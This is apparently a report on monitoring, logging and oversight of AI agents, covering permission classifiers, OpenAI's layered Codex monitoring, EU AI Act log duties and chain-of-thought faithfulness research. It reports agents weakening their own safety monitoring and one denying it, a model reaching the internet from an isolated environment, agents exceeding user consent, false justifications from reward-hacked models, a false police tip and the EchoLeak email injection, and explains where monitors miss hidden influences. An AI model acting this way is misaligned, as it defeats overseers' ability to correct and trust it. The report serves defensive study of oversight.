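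Permission is harder to check when it exists only in conversation. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A permission field with a definite scope would settle some of these cases, but nobody can list every permission in advance for an agent doing open-ended work.

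Whether a monitor should see the agent's own reasons is more contested. Anthropic removes them and the tool results, leaving the classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls, so that the agent's justification can't influence the decision. Adding the removed text made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test. But in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read an agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. That advantage depends on models continuing to write informative reasoning.

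These results are compatible because the monitors had different purposes. Anthropic's classifier checks whether a user authorised an action, and the agent's opinion is poor evidence of that. An agent's reasoning is more useful for detecting that it intends to cheat when its edits look ordinary, as in the programming tasks that Bobadilla and colleagues studied. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

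### Dashboards compared with automatic enforcement

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared a dashboard with systems that act on what they detect. Their own system, GAAT, adds fields to OpenTelemetry spans for the type of data involved, its sensitivity, the applicable legal jurisdiction and the chain of agents that passed it along. Each span is digitally signed so that later software can verify where the span came from. A rule engine then applies 25 fixed policies to each record.

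GAAT has five responses, numbered 0 to 4: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. Quarantine removes the agent's access to its tools and cuts its network connections. The response becomes stronger if the agent has broken rules recently:

level = min(4, *b* + ⌊*h* / *k*⌋)

Here *b* is the starting level for the violation, *h* is the number of recent violations and *k* is the number needed to raise the level by one. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With *k* = 2, a violation that starts at level 1 would reach level 3 if the agent had four recent violations. Agents with a burst of violations go straight to quarantine.

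The test used five agents that processed online orders containing EU citizens' personal data. Pathak and Jain ran 500 operations ten times and planted 25 violations in each run, such as missing consent or data sent to the wrong jurisdiction.

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar, a language for permission rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
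| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The dashboard predictably came last, but surprisingly, it still prevented some violations even though it had no automatic enforcement and took about 15 seconds to detect a problem. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished, and they don't explain what stopped the 27.1%. That figure, which TinyFish quotes in its essay on OpenTelemetry, shouldn't be treated as a general success rate for dashboards, because a company's own rate would depend on who was watching and how long its operations took.

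GAAT's median time to enforcement was 127 milliseconds, counted from the end of a span, when that step was already over. It can still prevent a violation that takes several steps. If an order agent passes personal data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States, GAAT can stop the last transfer after detecting the earlier ones. It would act too late to stop the kettle refund, which takes a single tool call. GAAT is closer to a very fast alert with an automatic response than to a check that holds each call.

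The central gateway checked operations before letting them proceed, but it prevented fewer violations than GAAT, probably because it lacked GAAT's extra fields. None of the rival systems received GAAT's record of how data had moved between agents, so a gateway could approve each transfer with no record that the data had started in the EU. When Pathak and Jain removed the step that adds context to GAAT's records, 12.4% of violations escaped, slightly more than the gateway's 10.6%. A gateway with the same fields might do as well as GAAT, or better, but they didn't test one.

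The GAAT paper also reports 99.7% prevention on 12,000 traces without planted violations, and describes this result as more representative of live use. But the roughly 37 escapes it reports are 0.3% of all 12,000 traces, not just those with violations. If only 5% of the traces contained a violation, as in the first test, 37 escapes would mean that GAAT prevented about 94% of violations. The first test's 98.3% is easier to interpret, although it covers only known types of violation in a small system that the authors built.

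A company also has to decide whether the agent can proceed when the check can't verify a record. In tests, GAAT let through 1.3% of forged records when it refused unverified high-risk operations and 18.4% when it allowed them. Refusing them reduced the system's availability by 8.2%. A shop might accept that reduction for refunds but not for questions about opening hours.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

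OpenAI monitors Codex mainly by reviewing runs while they are in progress and soon after they end. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of software followed by a human response. The details below come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
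| 0. Activation probes | Patterns inside the model as it runs | Flag anything suspicious, at the price of many false alarms |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of tests |
| 2. Investigative agent | The agent's full history | Reconstructs events and can run code in isolation to check evidence |
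| 3. Automated investigation | The history alongside network logs and other telemetry | Decides, for sensitive work, whether to alert a person |

Each layer uses more resources per case than the one before it and handles fewer cases. Layer 3 compares what the agent wrote with records made outside the agent, much as Vispute and Kadam's reconciler does.

Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn (the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and replying) and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room for more. A turn can last for hours, so a harmful action near the start might go unreviewed for a long time. OpenAI is moving towards running the reviewer at least every 30 minutes.

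Codex also has a blocking check called Auto-Review, which OpenAI requires for all internal use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The slower reviewer can look for patterns across many steps that a check on one action would miss.

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents has expanded during 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on an outside check of the system as it stood up to 21 July. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that published the work, put coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). By October OpenAI reported monitoring all internal Codex traffic, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends that claim to every internal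 deployment that uses tools. The outside check did not cover the expanded system, so the newer figures are OpenAI's own.

The monitoring has found problems, including some in the monitoring itself. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened safety monitoring. One agent denied it when the user asked. In the other case, the monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received an alert. Recording a finding and delivering an alert are separate steps, and either can fail on its own. A company can test delivery by scheduling a harmless alert and treating it as a fault if the alert doesn't arrive.

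The response to a flag depends on its severity. Only flags at the highest level page OpenAI's security team immediately. Neither October case received that rating, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has since updated Auto-Review to block attempts to turn off the monitoring, and it plans to shut down workloads that lack adequate monitoring.

The response was faster in a September case, which involved a model in training rather than Codex. The model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no connection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while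 it strengthened the isolation.

Eighteen minutes is quick for an intrusion that develops over hours or days. OpenAI also replayed its recording of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which began in tests where these monitors were not active. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

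The number of problems found is also a poor measure of how many occurred. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It adds that blocking an action limits what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without the block. If Auto-Review stops a deletion, the trace can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and restored the data.

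### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The company gets about 111 false alarms for every true one, so less than 1% of its alarms are right. Yet the monitor scores well on the measure in *monitoring monitorability*, which multiplies the share of harmful cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. This monitor would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90, while random guessing scores 0.25. The measure doesn't account for how rare harm is. To get one false alarm per true one, the company would need a monitor that wrongly flags only about one harmless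 action in 111,000.

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the day's 1,009 alarms take 84 hours. Eleven people working eight-hour shifts could barely finish them, with each person reviewing about 92 alarms that include, on average, less than one real case. By comparison, Anthropic's staff review roughly 30 monitoring summaries a week, according to Help Net Security.

People also pay less attention as they see more prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

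The gap may be smaller in practice, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Staff whose whole job is reviewing alarms would probably also do better. Still, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have raised the total from 937 to 943, so a tired person adds very little as a second check.

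A second automatic stage helps more. If a slower model reviews the 1,009 alarms, keeps eight of the nine true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people have 18 left to read, which takes an hour and a half. However, the system then misses one more harmful action a day. The calculation assumes that the slower model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if the same company made both.

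Claude Code's classifier has the same tradeoff. Its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 actions that went too far. Adding a second stage that reasons about each flag cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In the million-action company, the two-stage classifier would raise 4,000 false alarms a day, or about 480 for every harmful action caught.

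Most of these alarms never reach a person. They would overwhelm any team of reviewers if they did. The harness returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A blocking check can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than an alert that always goes to a person, as long as delaying a wrongly blocked action does no harm.

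If the monitor covers only 75% of the company's traffic and harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches about 6.8 of the ten harmful actions instead of nine. Random checks on traffic that passed, like the 5% that OpenAI sends on from its probes, can reveal what a monitor misses, but only slowly when misses are rare. With full coverage, the example monitor misses one harmful action a day, so a 5% sample would include one about every 20 days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

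## What the EU AI Act requires a system to log

Developers chose to keep most of the records covered so far. The European Union's AI Act will require some logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but it leaves most of the details to companies.

### The duties to record and keep logs

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a hiring agent to a supermarket, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

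Article 12 covers the system's design. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
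- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Article 19 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and Article 26 (the European Commission's *Article 26*) set how long providers and deployers, respectively, must keep the logs they control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

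None of the three articles explicitly requires a deployer to keep logging switched on. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record logs, and the other two cover logs already generated. The obligation to keep logging on probably comes from the deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions for use. The provider of a hiring agent should therefore specify in those instructions which logging settings deployers must not turn off.

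The phrase "under their control" also matters because several companies may hold parts of one agent's record. The supermarket might have only a list of scores, while the software company has the tool calls and a third company that runs the model has the prompts. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns in its guide to Article 12 against relying only on a supplier's logs, since the system may outlast the contract.

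### Which agents the duties cover

Whether the Act treats an agent as high-risk depends mainly on what the agent does. Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists one group of high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Another group is AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices.

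The kettle refund agent would probably be in neither group, while an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be in the first. Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk. The provider assesses this itself, but must document the assessment and register the system.

A company can also take on a provider's duties without building anything. If the supermarket uses a general office agent to reject job applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier then has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. That exception could leave the supermarket responsible for logs it cannot produce.

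### The list for biometric systems

Article 12 gives a detailed list of what to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The table compares the list with an OpenTelemetry trace.

| Minimum record under Article 12 | Closest field in an agent trace |
|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | Start and end of the top span |
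| Reference database that the system checked | Data source identifier on a `retrieval` span |
| Input data that led to a match | Input messages or tool arguments, if content capture is on |
| People who verified the result | None |

The trace would include much that the list omits, such as the model's version, the order of the tool calls and perhaps the agent's stated reasons. But with default settings it would lack the last two items in the table.

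The list requires input data only when the search finds a match. If a camera system fails to recognise someone in the database, the minimum record won't include the image. This protects the privacy of people who walk past the camera, but it makes missed matches hard to investigate.

Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which fields to log from the three purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects the first purpose with finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. On this reading, a hiring agent's log needs to include the applications the agent read, or at least references to stored copies. That reading seems right, so a trace recorded with content capture off would probably not be enough.

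*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the stronger claim that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. Recording what people do is good practice. For example, a log showing that a manager approved 200 rejections in ten minutes would be valuable evidence of weak oversight. The claim is less convincing as a reading of the law, because Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for biometric systems.

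### The new dates

The logging duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them without changing the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
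| Machinery | Through separate rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when the duties start | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule for existing systems could exempt many agents. If the software company first sells its hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting Article 12. Agents change often, however, and a provider that replaces the underlying model twice a year will need to know whether that counts as a significant change. The regulation's explanation of this rule gives no examples of one.

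The regulation mentions agents only in a list of technologies that helps to show which organisations are qualified to assess which systems for compliance. The list includes "agentic AI" under emerging technologies, but it adds no logging requirements for agents.

### The unfinished standards

The EU attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements. Two of these standards deal with logging.

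The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026.

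The European standard is prEN 18229-1, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) presents as a draft for comment. The draft builds on the international standard and groups the events to log under the purposes in Article 12. It also sets requirements for how a company decides which events to record, so it may give the provider of a hiring agent a method for choosing fields instead of a finished list.

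*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comment, but neither was finished.

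Early in 2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave less than six months before the first duties apply. A provider that waits for the final text would have little time to change what its agent records, so it makes sense to start from the three purposes now.

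### What investigators need

The Act requires systems to log much less than some researchers think an investigation needs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework based on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the kettle run, standing instructions that didn't tell the agent to check a policy's date would be a system factor. Contextual factors include problems with an agent's information and tools, so the outdated policy in the search results and the refund tool's missing date check would both count. The agent's failure to compare the two policies' dates would be a cognitive error, a term they use without assuming that agents think as people do.

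To test such explanations, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

| Information | What Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including written reasoning | Events relevant to the three purposes |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, settings and change logs, with secure access for investigators | Technical documentation, as a separate duty from logging |
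| Tool information | Each tool's actions, errors and state before, during and after use, and how the agent gained access | No specific list |

The tool information would help with the kettle refund. A record of how the agent gained access could show whether it used its own account or an employee's, and the order's state before the refund would show whether someone had already refunded it.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal private data. Public notices described the attack, but not why Copilot followed the instructions. To explain that, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and the history of changes to its defences. Article 12 might not apply, because an office assistant is unlikely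 to be high-risk in ordinary use.

The framework is a proposal, and Ezell and colleagues worked from public information about EchoLeak. They have not shown how often each item would change an investigation's conclusion. Evidence of this would help a company that can't keep everything more than a longer list would.

### Personal data and retention periods

A complete log of a hiring agent would contain thousands of people's work histories, addresses and perhaps medical details. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep identifiable personal data only as long as the purpose of processing it requires. The AI Act does not override the GDPR, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

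The two laws are easier to reconcile than they seem. The logging duty gives a company a good reason to keep the records that Article 12 requires, but a much weaker reason to keep every message the harness captured or to keep anything for years in case it proves useful.

Model providers may delete their copies much sooner than the supermarket needs them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If similar terms still apply and a rejected applicant complains after 90 days, the model provider's copy will probably be gone, so the supermarket or the software company would need to have kept one.

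Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer periods for agents that handle riskier work, such as financial decisions. For a high-risk system in the EU, the default would normally have to be at least six months. The Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months could be too short for a hiring system if applicants often complain later than that.

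Companies can reduce the privacy risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. They can also put a redacted log in an incident report and give the full version only to investigators. But redaction can remove the most important evidence. If a hiring agent treats applicants differently because of their names, investigators can't detect this from a log without names. In such cases, keeping a separate, protected copy is safer than permanently deleting the names.

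The 2026 amendments partly address this problem by letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. Companies have to restrict access to the data, use techniques such as pseudonyms, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This narrow exception doesn't justify putting every applicant's ethnicity in the ordinary log.

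### Accountability without reasons

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI undermines accountability if people cannot monitor it, and that AI must not become harder to scrutinise as it becomes more capable. The essay begins with recent incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

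The argument is persuasive for records of actions. Without a log, the police might be unable to establish that an agent sent the tip, let alone which company was running it. But accountability may not require a record of the agent's reasons. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without learning how the defect arose, and lawmakers could apply a similar rule to agents.

That reply is more convincing for compensation than for prevention, since a company that pays for the harm still has to find out what to fix. Some legal questions also depend on the reasons for a decision. An employer may legally reject an applicant for lacking a qualification but not for their ethnicity, and the tool call that sends the rejection could be identical in both cases. Comparing results across many applicants can reveal a pattern of discrimination, but it may not show why one person was rejected.

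Article 12 does not mention an agent's reasons. A hiring agent that does not record its reasons could therefore comply, provided its other records served the article's three purposes.

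## Whether written reasoning says what drove the decision

A hiring agent might record "lacks a required certificate" as its reason for rejecting an applicant it would have accepted under a different name. An auditor would then find a lawful reason in the log for an unlawful decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reports the factors that drove its decision. Researchers can't look those factors up, so they usually introduce one themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

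### Anthropic's hint experiment

The best-known test of this kind, reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position, but according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), their explanations never mentioned the arrangement.

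Anthropic's version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If its answer moves to the hinted option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it. They set all other cases aside.
4. They check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. The share of influenced answers with a mention is the faithfulness rate.

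The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, a snippet of grading code that revealed the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

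Here is the calculation for an invented set of 200 four-option questions, where the hint always suggests an option other than the model's original answer.

| Answer with the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 150 | Not counted |
| Moved to the hinted option | 40 | 10 |
| Moved to one of the other two options | 10 | Not counted |

Of the 40 answers that moved to the hinted option, 10 came with reasoning that mentioned the hint, so the faithfulness rate is 25%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Ten answers moved to the two options that nobody had hinted at, about five to each, so about five of the 40 probably moved by chance too. That leaves about 35 answers that the hint changed. If all ten mentions are among them, the rate is about 29%. Anthropic tried to correct for guessing, although METR has argued that the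 correction may not work in every case.

In a separate test on reward hacking, the researchers rewarded models during training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that they often made up false arguments for the wrong answer instead. A false argument is worse than an omission because an investigator would find an apparently complete explanation and have no reason to keep looking. But the researchers deliberately trained these models to cheat, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent leaves out what drove its decision.

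### Why the percentages vary

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hints moved the answer to a chosen wrong option in 10,276 cases, and the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more:

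| Hint | Share of influenced answers that mention it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question label this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models' written reasoning mentioned hints that involved breaking rules fairly often, but mentioned social pressure much less often. This is a problem for a shop with a refund agent, because customers are far more likely to apply social pressure, such as writing "your colleague said this would be fine", than to supply a hint that involves breaking rules.

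DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criterion for a mention was probably looser. The judge also had a large effect. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A faithfulness rate is therefore useful for comparing models or hints within one study, but a company shouldn't apply a published rate to its own logs.

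Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling these omissions unfaithful. A model's internal computation runs in parallel across many parts, so any short written explanation has to leave some of it out. They argue that if the reasoning is only incomplete, a model given more attempts should eventually mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts rose to almost 90% for one small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hints were tags or visual marks, extra attempts made hardly any difference. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written steps even when those steps never named it.

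The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one is fair, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because a log contains one attempt, not 16, and may leave out the factor that mattered.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), where CoT means chain of thought, tested whether this explains the low rates. METR chose maths problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. Some clues took work to understand, such as one that gave the answer, 4056, as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4002.

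METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs out of 21,272 when the clues were too hard for the models to use without written reasoning. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a model passes if it either states that it used the clue or writes out every major step of working it out. In METR's invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model gives a false source for the calculation, but a reader can still see that the number didn't come from the maths problem. Under the stricter test of whether the model mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

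METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem itself. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of the genuine solutions. It did almost as well on easy clues, which models often used without mentioning them in their reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore still be informative, because a reader can detect what the model did even where its account is false or incomplete.

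This kind of detection is easier with maths problems, because when a model jumps to an answer it could not have derived, its written argument is obviously missing steps. But the kettle agent's reasoning, "The order is inside the window", would look equally complete whether the agent had relied on the 60-day rule or on the customer's pleading.

Newer models show much the same pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models with hints that either gave the answer directly or required a calculation. With direct hints, models silently chose the hinted option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With hints that required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. Some models could do these calculations without writing them down, but they usually wrote them down anyway. Dhoot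 notes that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

Even when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, a model may take some factors into account without writing about them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient. The model may have to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step. Its written reasoning would be necessary for the diagnosis but would not have to show how age affected it.

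Researchers tested four open-weight models on difficult problems, including diagnosis, and looked at answers that a model almost never gave without written reasoning. In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers among these, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a doctor might not mention a patient's sex in every diagnosis either. In a hiring decision, failing to mention the influence of an applicant's sex would hide what an auditor was looking for.

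### Predicting behaviour from reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) examines how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, leaving aside whether the agent's reasoning is a true account. It uses three types of test, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives examples of each.

| Type | What the monitor has to predict | Example |
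|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted factor influenced the answer | An instruction to get answers wrong on purpose |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorems it applied to a maths problem |
| Outcome | Whether the output has a certain property | A claim to have finished a task when information was missing |

The score, also used in the earlier false-alarm example, is the share of true cases caught multiplied by the share of other cases correctly left alone, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the measure, shows that the more common F1 score would rate the same monitor as nearly perfect if almost every case were a true one.

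Intervention tests pose a problem for this score, because nobody can tell which individual answers the planted factor caused. The model might have given some of them anyway. The solution is to calculate the smallest share that the factor must have caused:

minimum share = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is how often the model gives the answer with the factor present, and *p*₀ is how often it does so without it. Suppose a refund agent grants 60% of borderline requests when customers say they have shopped there for years, and 45% when they don't. At least (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%, of the refunds to the self-described loyal customers depended on that remark. If the monitor finds that the remark played a part in the reasoning for only 5% of those refunds, it scores 5 / 25, or 0.2, on the cases it should catch. If it finds this for 25% or more, it scores 1. This scoring is lenient, since the true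 share may be higher than the minimum.

On OpenAI's tests, leading reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall, compared with 0.25 for random guessing, and longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. But these averages combine very different kinds of influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) compared two versions of the same influence on seven models. In one version, a user choosing a flight mentions in passing that an airline has been criticised for its labour practices. In the other, the user tells the model to act on this detail and hide that it did so.

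The monitor knew exactly which detail to look for. When the user had told the model to hide the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of changed decisions, because models tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. On OpenAI's measure, the passing remarks scored as follows:

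| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 0.16 |
| Ratings, such as grading essays | 0.49 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a pattern in the example answers | 0.18 |
| Choosing a software library and writing code | 0.81 |

A developer can make this worse by accident. Duzan and Stickland added system prompts like those companies might use to keep a model on topic, such as an instruction to base its analysis on price, timing and convenience. In the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to as low as 5%, but the remarks still influenced the decisions. An instruction like "consider only our refund policy" could similarly keep the customer's pleading out of the agent's written reasoning while the pleading still influenced its decision.

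A high monitoring score doesn't establish that written reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's accuracy may be enough for a company that only wants to catch bad refunds, but an employer that has to give an applicant the true reason for a rejection also needs the reasoning to be faithful.

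### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for help with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either described the outlook directly or contained raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

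When an answer followed the user's outlook, the researchers checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the outlook.

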